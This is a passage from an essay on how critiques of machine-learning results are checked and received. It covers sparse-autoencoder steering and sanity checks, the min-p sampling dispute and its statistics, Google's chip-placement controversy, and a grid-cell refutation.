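Other parts of the rebuttal are stronger. On the score for including the concept, SAEs nearly caught up with prompting when both used the new labels, so easier labels alone can't explain the improvement. The approach also worked at a network depth that Jørgensen and Hansen hadn't used to tune it. Wrong labels probably explain some of the poor results in AxBench. The two papers can both be right, because the rebuttal shows that carefully selected features can steer well, whereas AxBench tested how well SAEs steer towards concepts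 on a given list.

AxBench's critique of SAEs therefore still holds, but in a narrower form. Potts, who co-wrote AxBench, answered the rebuttal with his song in June 2026. In its notes he repeated the paper's argument but didn't examine the new experiments, so readers have to judge the rebuttal's comparison with LoRA for themselves.

Potts also writes that from about May 2024 to March 2025, people treated SAEs as if they were the whole of interpretability, and most negative evaluations had little influence. By his account, opinion changed only when influential insiders began to express doubts, and then so abruptly that he calls the reaction irrational. He is a critic describing the reception of his own side's work. If he is right, though, readers first underrated the critiques and later overrated them, and their opinion didn't depend much in either period on how well anyone had checked the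 evidence.

Money limits who can do such checks. Potts estimates that retraining the SAEs used in AxBench from scratch would cost more than $200,000 in computing alone. Jørgensen and Hansen could use the published SAEs, and most of their experiments each finished within 24 hours on a single machine. If the SAEs had been private, most university groups could not have afforded to re-test the critique.

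Two newer critiques test SAEs with the same kind of random comparison that Adebayo and colleagues used on saliency maps. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (ICLR 2026) reports that SAEs often get similar interpretability scores on a trained language model and on one with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps parts of the SAE random and finds only modest losses on several measures. Its ICML 2026 version also reports that, in an artificial test with known features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features. The February preprint gave a single figure, 9%, and didn't single out the exception. The later version is more precise, but comparing the two doesn't show whether reviewers asked for the change.

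The saliency dispute suggests asking, for both, whether the scores reflect structure in the input. A random network still passes on much of its input's structure, so an SAE trained on it may find real features of the text rather than anything the model learned. Similar scores for random and trained networks would then show that the scores are a poor test of what a model has learned, but not that SAEs trained on real models find nothing. The ICLR critique draws roughly this limited conclusion, that high scores alone guarantee little.

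### How long the checks took, and which critiques got them

| Critique | Attacked result | Who checked it | Time to first published check | What happened to the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsen | Apple's puzzle results | Readers, the Apple team and other groups | Days | Shrank, but the River Crossing objection stood |
| Ivanova and colleagues | GSM-Symbolic | Other researchers, with further significance tests | Under two years | Stood for some models but not others |
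| Makelov, Lange and Nanda | Subspace patching | Developers of an attacked method | About two months | The example stood; its importance is disputed |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Saliency maps | Other researchers | About three years | Shrank |
| Wu and colleagues (AxBench) | Steering with SAEs | Jørgensen and Hansen | 16 months | Shrank |

Some rebuttals of AI results have been re-tested, and how soon this happens seems to depend on how much work the test takes. Readers could check Lawsen's arithmetic in an afternoon, and anyone with access to the models could run the puzzles. A fair test of AxBench needed a new way of labelling features. A critique can shape opinion for a year or more while someone builds the tools to check it, and SAEs lost much of their popularity before Jørgensen and Hansen published.

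Fame probably mattered as well, since both Apple's paper and the reply made headlines. Several people who answered had a stake in a method or in a view about whether models reason, and prior doubts about a result can bias a re-test just as they bias a review. For instance, Jørgensen and Hansen wanted to test SAEs more fairly, and the uneven comparison with LoRA happens to favour SAEs.

None of the five critiques was a false refutation, but most claimed more than the evidence could support. These proportions can't be applied to critiques in general, because the table includes a dispute only if somebody replied. It therefore omits sound critiques that everyone accepted and bad ones that nobody read closely. Critiques that overreach are probably over-represented, because they give opponents an easy reason to reply. Measuring how often critiques are re-tested would require listing every critique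 from a particular conference or month, before knowing what happened to each, and then counting the ones that nobody re-tested.

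## Cases: critiques that were resisted, rejected or made to answer

Critics in machine learning often say that their own work faced harder questions than the work it attacked, but they have an obvious reason to think a rejection undeserved. The dispute over min-p sampling, the method in the ICLR talk that Schaeffer and two co-authors re-analysed, is easier to judge than most because both sides have published data.

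### How min-p works

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and drawing one according to those probabilities. A *sampler* limits which tokens can be drawn. Basic sampling keeps them all. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's.

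Suppose the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p set to 0.9 keeps the first three. Min-p set to 0.1 has a cut-off of 8%, a tenth of 80%, so it keeps only the first. If the top token had a probability of 20%, the cut-off would fall to 2% and min-p would keep more tokens.

Users also choose a *temperature*. Raising it makes unlikely tokens more likely, so the text becomes more varied but eventually turns into nonsense. In one example from the paper, a model finishing a sentence about rainbows gives the word "light" a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 and 34.4% at temperature 3. Nguyen and colleagues argue that min-p keeps text coherent at temperatures where other samplers fail, because its cut-off adjusts to the model's confidence.

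### What the reviewers accepted

Nguyen and colleagues gave an oral presentation of the paper at ICLR 2025, and its review scores ranked 18th among all submissions. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* by Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) attacks all four of the paper's lines of evidence: human ratings, benchmark scores, ratings by a language model, and adoption by other programmers.

The adoption figures show how lightly the reviewers checked. The submitted paper claimed that over 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p, with a combined 1.1 million stars (the site's equivalent of likes). Three of the four reviewers and the area chair praised the method's adoption. Schaeffer and colleagues counted the stars of eight leading language-model projects and got about 453,000, less than half the total claimed for min-p.

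That count makes the claim look doubtful but doesn't refute it. If the other repositories had an average of 12 stars each, the total would be about 1.1 million. Nguyen and colleagues settled the matter by explaining that they had searched GitHub for terms like "min_p", which they now acknowledge "produced many false positives". They replaced the figures with the combined stars of projects that offer min-p as an option, 667,000 in a later version. The critics object that this measures the popularity of the projects, since many of their users may never have turned min-p on.

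The reviewers also failed to ask which model had written the texts in one experiment and which had judged them. The revised paper names both. So a selective conference accepted the attacked result with little checking of some claims that a reader could have questioned without running any experiments.

### Re-analysing the ratings

In the first human study, 54 people rated stories from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity. The stories were generated at three temperatures and in two settings that the paper called low and high diversity. The submitted paper reported scores for min-p and top-p and claimed that min-p consistently scored higher in all settings. Schaeffer and colleagues found in the public data that the participants had also rated basic sampling. The paper hadn't mentioned these scores, which made up a third of the total.

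The original authors added the missing scores after the critics pointed out the omission. The added scores weaken the case for min-p considerably. In the low-diversity settings, basic sampling had a higher average than min-p in four of the six comparisons, at temperatures 1 and 2. At temperature 1, stories from basic sampling scored 7.08 for diversity, against 5.83 for min-p.

The paper had supported its claim with a single statistical test that pooled every setting, so the test couldn't show that min-p did better in each one. The test also favored min-p by comparing it with a badly chosen competitor. In the low-diversity condition, top-p was set to 0.1 and scored only about 2 out of 10 for diversity.

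The critics therefore ran separate tests on the high-diversity settings, which the first author had publicly told them to concentrate on. They compared min-p with two other samplers on two measures at three temperatures, for a total of 12 tests. Five favoured min-p at the 0.05 level and two at the stricter 0.01 level. A significant result is more likely to arise by chance in 12 tests than in one, so the critics also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. After the correction, one comparison remained significant at 0.05 and none at 0.01.

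These tests refute the claim that the study had shown an advantage in every setting, but they don't show that the samplers are equally good. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, though often by very little, which is what we would expect if it had a small real advantage and the study was too small to confirm it. But the 12 results aren't independent, because the same people rated the same stories and each min-p score appears in two comparisons.

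The choice of stories may matter as much as the choice of sampler. The study used only three texts from each sampler per setting. Basic sampling has no diversity setting, so the study in effect tested it twice at temperature 1, and its quality scores were 7.55 and 7.96. Most of min-p's leads in the high-diversity settings are smaller than that 0.41 gap. Generating more stories would solve this problem, but having more people rate the same ones wouldn't.

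The critique's introduction claims more than its evidence supports. It states that min-p "does not improve quality or diversity", but the discussion, which fits the ratings better, says that more research would be needed to establish whether all samplers perform about equally well.

The critics also read the participants' written comments and counted how many preferred each sampler. More people preferred basic sampling than min-p, and min-p was only slightly ahead of top-p. The submitted paper had claimed that participants frequently described min-p's texts as more coherent and creative, while the revised version says only that they had varied views. Since the critics did the count themselves, somebody who doesn't know which sampler is which should repeat it. The critics posted their classifications, so this would take an afternoon.

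### A second study and a disputed digit

In response, Nguyen and colleagues ran another human study. They had found that the software in their first study applied the temperature after the sampler had removed tokens, which made the samplers more alike. The new software applied the temperature first. They also recruited participants with experience of judging AI text, gave them more time, and showed them one complete story per setting instead of three short extracts.

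| Temperature and setting | Basic: quality / diversity | Top-p: quality / diversity | Min-p: quality / diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low diversity | 7.43 / 6.70 | 6.67 / 6.23 | 7.57 / 6.97 |
| 1, high diversity | 7.20 / 6.50 | 7.20 / 6.53 | 7.33 / 6.63 |
| 2, low diversity | 1.03 / 1.07 | 7.37 / 6.97 | 7.50 / 7.10 |
| 2, high diversity | 1.30 / 1.33 | 1.37 / 1.37 | 6.03 / 7.80 |
| 3, low diversity | 1.03 / 1.07 | 1.23 / 1.27 | 5.80 / 5.90 |
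| 3, high diversity | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.03 / 1.07 | 1.27 / 1.30 |

In two rows, min-p produced readable stories while both competitors produced gibberish. The original authors think this confirms their main claim. The critics reply that nobody has to use those settings. Min-p's own stories were better at lower temperatures, where the other samplers also worked, so a user who wants the best story gains little by switching to min-p.

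An important number in this reply is the table's diversity score of 7.80 for min-p at temperature 2 in the high-diversity setting, the highest in the study. If it is right, users could give up some quality to get more variety than any other combination offers, which is what min-p was supposed to make possible. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the original authors' posted data give 5.80. If so, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 in this setting made min-p's stories worse on both quality and diversity. Anyone with the data can check this by recalculating the average, and the answer affects the conclusion more than some of the statistical arguments do.

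Much of the dispute comes from how the two sides compare samplers. Nguyen and colleagues hold the temperature fixed, arguing that users commonly choose a temperature first. The critics compare each sampler at its best temperature. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, Mistral 7B answered 18.4% correctly with min-p at temperature 1.5, and 0.7% with top-p. At temperature 0.7, it answered 35.2% correctly with min-p and 36.1% with top-p. Min-p is much more accurate at temperature 1.5, but a user who only wants correct answers would do better at 0.7, where the choice of sampler hardly matters.

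### The sweep that had to be repeated

The critics' largest experiment compared the samplers at their best settings on GSM8K. They ran nine models, each in a base version and one trained to follow instructions, at 31 temperatures. For top-k (which keeps a fixed number of tokens), top-p and min-p, they also tried six values of each sampler's own setting. Basic sampling has no setting besides temperature, so they tried fewer combinations for it.

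Schaeffer and colleagues drew the same number of combinations of settings at random for each sampler, so that none could win just because more settings had been tried for it. They recorded each sampler's best score and averaged it over 150 repeats, for every number of combinations from 1 to 100. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and that top-p did better for the other three.

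The original authors then found that the critics had used a prompt format meant for Llama models on every model. The critics had copied it from the original authors' public notebook, which didn't yet carry a warning. They ran the whole sweep again with the standard format and got nearly identical results, except that min-p now scored higher on the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The two sweeps took about 6,000 hours of computing on A100 processors.

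The objection was useful even though it changed little. Before the re-run, readers couldn't have known whether the wrong format had hidden an advantage for min-p. The re-run ruled that out for most of the models. Few reviewers would have found the problem, because they would have needed to know how the original authors meant people to use the notebook.

The Gemma exception remains unexplained. Schaeffer and colleagues report in the notes to their code that the testing software mishandles the prompt template of exactly these two models. They discovered the error while adding other benchmarks and decided not to update the software, to avoid changing conditions partway through their sweeps. The error might have produced min-p's advantage, hidden a larger one or had nothing to do with it. Re-running those two models with corrected software would narrow down the possibilities and need only a small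 fraction of the original computation.

The sweep also tests only part of the attacked result. It measures accuracy on maths problems, not whether stories are creative or varied. In a separate GSM8K comparison with 20 settings per sampler, Nguyen and colleagues report that min-p gave a better combination of accuracy and diversity than top-p. A critic disputing that claim would have to measure diversity as well.

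For creative writing, the original paper had a language model judge each sampler's texts against texts from basic sampling at temperature 1, and counted how often the judge picked the sampler's. The critics noticed that the paper had reported the better of two scores for min-p at temperature 1 (52.0%, not 50.1%) but the worse of two for top-p (50.1%, not 50.4%). The revised paper uses the higher top-p score. The change makes no practical difference, because each of these figures has a margin of error of about 3.7 points.

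The revised paper's main table shows a score of 56.5% for min-p at temperature 1.5, but leaves out a second run of the same setting with a different random seed. That run, included in the paper's full results, scored 52.9%. With the same margin of error, that score alone isn't enough to distinguish min-p from basic sampling.

Nguyen and colleagues also point to replications by people outside their team. They report that the developers of a later sampler, Top-nσ, confirmed min-p's advantage on benchmarks at medium and high temperatures. This is some evidence in min-p's favor, since people promoting a competitor would rather find that min-p was weak. But it supports the claim about high temperatures, which the critics dispute less than the claim that min-p is better overall.

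### What happened to the critique

The two sides met twice. The original authors corrected several figures and thanked Schaeffer and Kazdan for "constructive discussions", but they still conclude that min-p is better in both quality and diversity. Schaeffer complains that the authors made the changes after review had ended, so no reviewer approved the new evidence. The authors described some of the changes in a public comment, which he considers incomplete and misleading. He says that when the critics contacted the ICLR programme chairs, the chairs told them to post a comment on the paper's public page.

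The main source for what happened next is Schaeffer (2026), an April blog post titled *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*. Schaeffer writes in one place that reviewers had rejected the critique "multiple times" and in another that they had rejected it twice. For ICML 2026, the critics added a second case, another sampling paper that ICLR had chosen for an oral, and presented the submission as a paper on evaluation standards. It was then sent for an ethics review on the grounds that it might insinuate misconduct, and the ethics reviewer asked the critics to remove "targeted/accusatory framing". Schaeffer doesn't say what ICML decided.

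He also quotes a reviewer who called the work unprofessional and urged the critics to contact the original authors, which they had already done. Another thought it unwise to target a particular paper or group. Others suggested a workshop or the reproducibility challenge, and one called the proposed standards largely well known and gave the paper 1 out of 4 for originality.

If the quotations are representative, the critique met much more resistance than its target, but the reviewers didn't necessarily check it more carefully. None of the quoted objections identifies a wrong number, a bad test or a bug. Schaeffer chose the quotations, and he may have left out technical criticisms that he found less revealing. The original authors made the most searching check of the critique that either side describes when they questioned the prompt format.

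Some of the objections may also have been reasonable. A conference can decide that a long examination of one paper would interest too few of its readers, and it can require critiques to be as original as other submissions. The proposed refutations track would change that policy, but reviewers who follow the existing policy aren't necessarily protecting anyone.

Tone is a fair concern too. In their 2025 paper, the critics called the adoption figures "unsubstantiated". In his 2026 post, Schaeffer repeatedly calls them "fabricated", which implies that the original authors made them up. His own description of the search for "min-p" suggests that they counted carelessly instead. He doesn't say whether the ICML submission used the stronger word. If it did, the ethics reviewer had good reason to ask for a change, and the critics could have made it without removing any evidence.

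The post also goes further than the paper by treating it as settled that min-p does not increase diversity, and using this to attack a second result, *Artificial Hivemind*, which won a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025. That paper found that language models give strikingly similar answers. The researchers tried min-p as a remedy, but 81% of pairs of answers still scored above 0.7 for similarity, and they concluded that the solution would have to come from how models are trained. Schaeffer replies that they tested a sampler that never increased diversity, so their experiment provides little evidence about samplers that do.

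He is right that the failure of one sampler can't rule out all the others. But his premise is stronger than his earlier conclusion that more research was needed. He bases a further critique on one that conferences had repeatedly turned down, and leaves out its cautious sentences. He makes a similar complaint about the original min-p paper, which later researchers trusted because ICLR had honoured it.

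Schaeffer is more tentative about the second sampling paper, on a method called p-less. That paper reported that p-less consistently beat existing samplers, including min-p. He points to the paper's own wider search of settings, in which top-p scored 0.264 and p-less 0.267 on GSM8K with one model. He also says the differences largely vanish in his group's equal-tuning experiments, but calls these results preliminary. Reviewers who received the combined paper could reasonably have treated its two cases differently, since the first rested on a finished sweep.

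### Google's chip placement

Unlike the min-p critics, who could run their opponents' code from the start, critics of Google's chip-design method could not run all of it. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone outside Google has tested the method as its inventors described it.

In June 2021, *Nature* published a paper by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and others at Google about arranging the large blocks on a computer chip, such as its memory. A neural network places the blocks one by one and then receives a score that rewards short wires and penalises congestion. Before the network is used on a new chip, it is trained on others, a stage called pre-training. The paper reported that the method produced layouts at least as good as those of human engineers in under six hours. Google used the method in designing its own AI processors.

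Google's own researchers were among the first to dispute the result. In 2022 the company refused to let one group publish a critique. A Google manager said the company had investigated the group's technical claims and found that the critique didn't meet its standards. Researchers who write an internal critique can't easily appeal such a decision, and outsiders can't tell from the manager's statement whether the company found real errors or was protecting a prominent result.

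Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published an outside test in 2023. Google had released code, but some components only in a form that people can't read, so the group rebuilt them. They reported that older approaches often matched or beat Google's. One of these was simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that improve it. Kahng had welcomed Google's paper in a commentary for *Nature*, which he retracted later in 2023.

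Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, combined this with other evidence in a 2024 article in *Communications of the ACM*. He argued that the *Nature* paper had left out methods and data that readers needed to check its claims. Much of the paper's evidence came from Google's private chip designs, which other groups couldn't use.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in November 2024 with *That Chip Has Sailed*. They stressed that *Nature* had peer-reviewed their paper, whereas the San Diego study was an invited conference paper without peer review. They also pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, and claimed that he had relied on an unpublished critique without disclosing that he had co-written it.

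More importantly, they complained that the San Diego group hadn't run the method described in *Nature*. The group had skipped pre-training, so the network began each chip with no experience. It had used 26 programs instead of 512 to collect practice data, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. According to the reply, it had also stopped training before the results levelled off, and had tested on older kinds of chip than those in the *Nature* paper.

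The missing pre-training matters most, because the inventors present learning from earlier chips as the method's main advantage. A test without it can show that the network does badly when trained from scratch, but can't refute a claim about a pre-trained network. The San Diego group left it out because Google hadn't released a pre-trained network and had reported results without one in its instructions for the public code. The test did depart from the inventors' method, as they objected, but the group was right that it couldn't have followed that method exactly.

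The other complaints are easier to settle, at least in principle. More processors and longer training cost money but need no secret data, so an independent group could add them one at a time and see whether the ranking changed. If simulated annealing still won with the full computing budget, the complaint about resources would fail. A reversal would show that the 2023 test had been unfair to Google's method. The group would also have to tune the older approaches to a comparable degree.

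*Nature* looked at the paper again after the critics complained. In September 2023 it attached a notice telling readers that others had questioned the performance claims and that the editors were investigating. A year later it published an addendum in which the authors gave more detail about the method, and around the same time Google released a pre-trained network. Goldie and her co-authors treat the addendum as proof that the journal had considered the criticisms and rejected them. The editors did let the paper stand, but they could do that without testing a chip layout or deciding every technical question in the paper's favour.

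By the end of 2024, both sides had therefore faced more questions than most researchers ever do. The attacked result had been through peer review, an outside test and an editorial investigation, and its authors had checked the San Diego study for departures from their procedure. Each side's appeal to peer review is weaker evidence than these direct checks. Reviewers at *Nature* wouldn't normally repeat such an expensive experiment, and the lack of review at the conference doesn't show whether 26 data-collecting programs were too few.

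### Critiques that reached publication

Some critics describe a hard review that ended in acceptance. In 2023 Andreas Kirsch, a co-author of the min-p paper, published a reproducibility study in TMLR of a method for choosing which training examples a neural network can do without. Most of the original findings held up, but one of the scores for ranking examples didn't work before training, contrary to the original paper's claim. Kirsch had to push back against indifferent reviewers, which suggests that the study was hard to publish but not that reviewers inspected it more closely than they would a new method.

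In 2022 the main track of NeurIPS, a large conference, also accepted a refutation, by Schaeffer and two colleagues. It concerned *grid cells*, brain cells that fire when an animal reaches any of a set of regularly spaced places. Earlier papers had reported that neural networks trained to keep track of their position develop similar units on their own, which suggested an explanation for why brains have grid cells. The critics trained many networks, found that the pattern appeared only with particular design choices, and argued that researchers had built it into the networks through those choices.

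Some of the original authors soon replied that their theory had already predicted which designs would produce the pattern and which wouldn't. On that reading, many of the networks that failed in the critics' tests were ones the theory had predicted would fail. As with several other critiques, publication led to a more specific argument. The two sides could agree about most of the networks and still disagree about whether the successful designs were natural choices or convenient ones.

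Schaeffer remembers the period before publication as the hardest. He had started his research career by failing to reproduce this work, which had appeared in *Nature* and as two NeurIPS spotlights, and he says people accused him of incompetence and laziness. He submitted the refutation only after his adviser had removed him from the lab and he felt he had no future in research. This is his account alone, but if a student in that position gives up before submitting, the abandoned critique is not counted in acceptance rates.

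After the paper came out, more than a dozen people told him privately that they had also failed to replicate the earlier results. People who had succeeded had little reason to write to him, so we can't tell from the messages how often attempts failed. But several researchers had tested a prominent result without making the outcome public, so neither the original authors nor anyone else could check their work.
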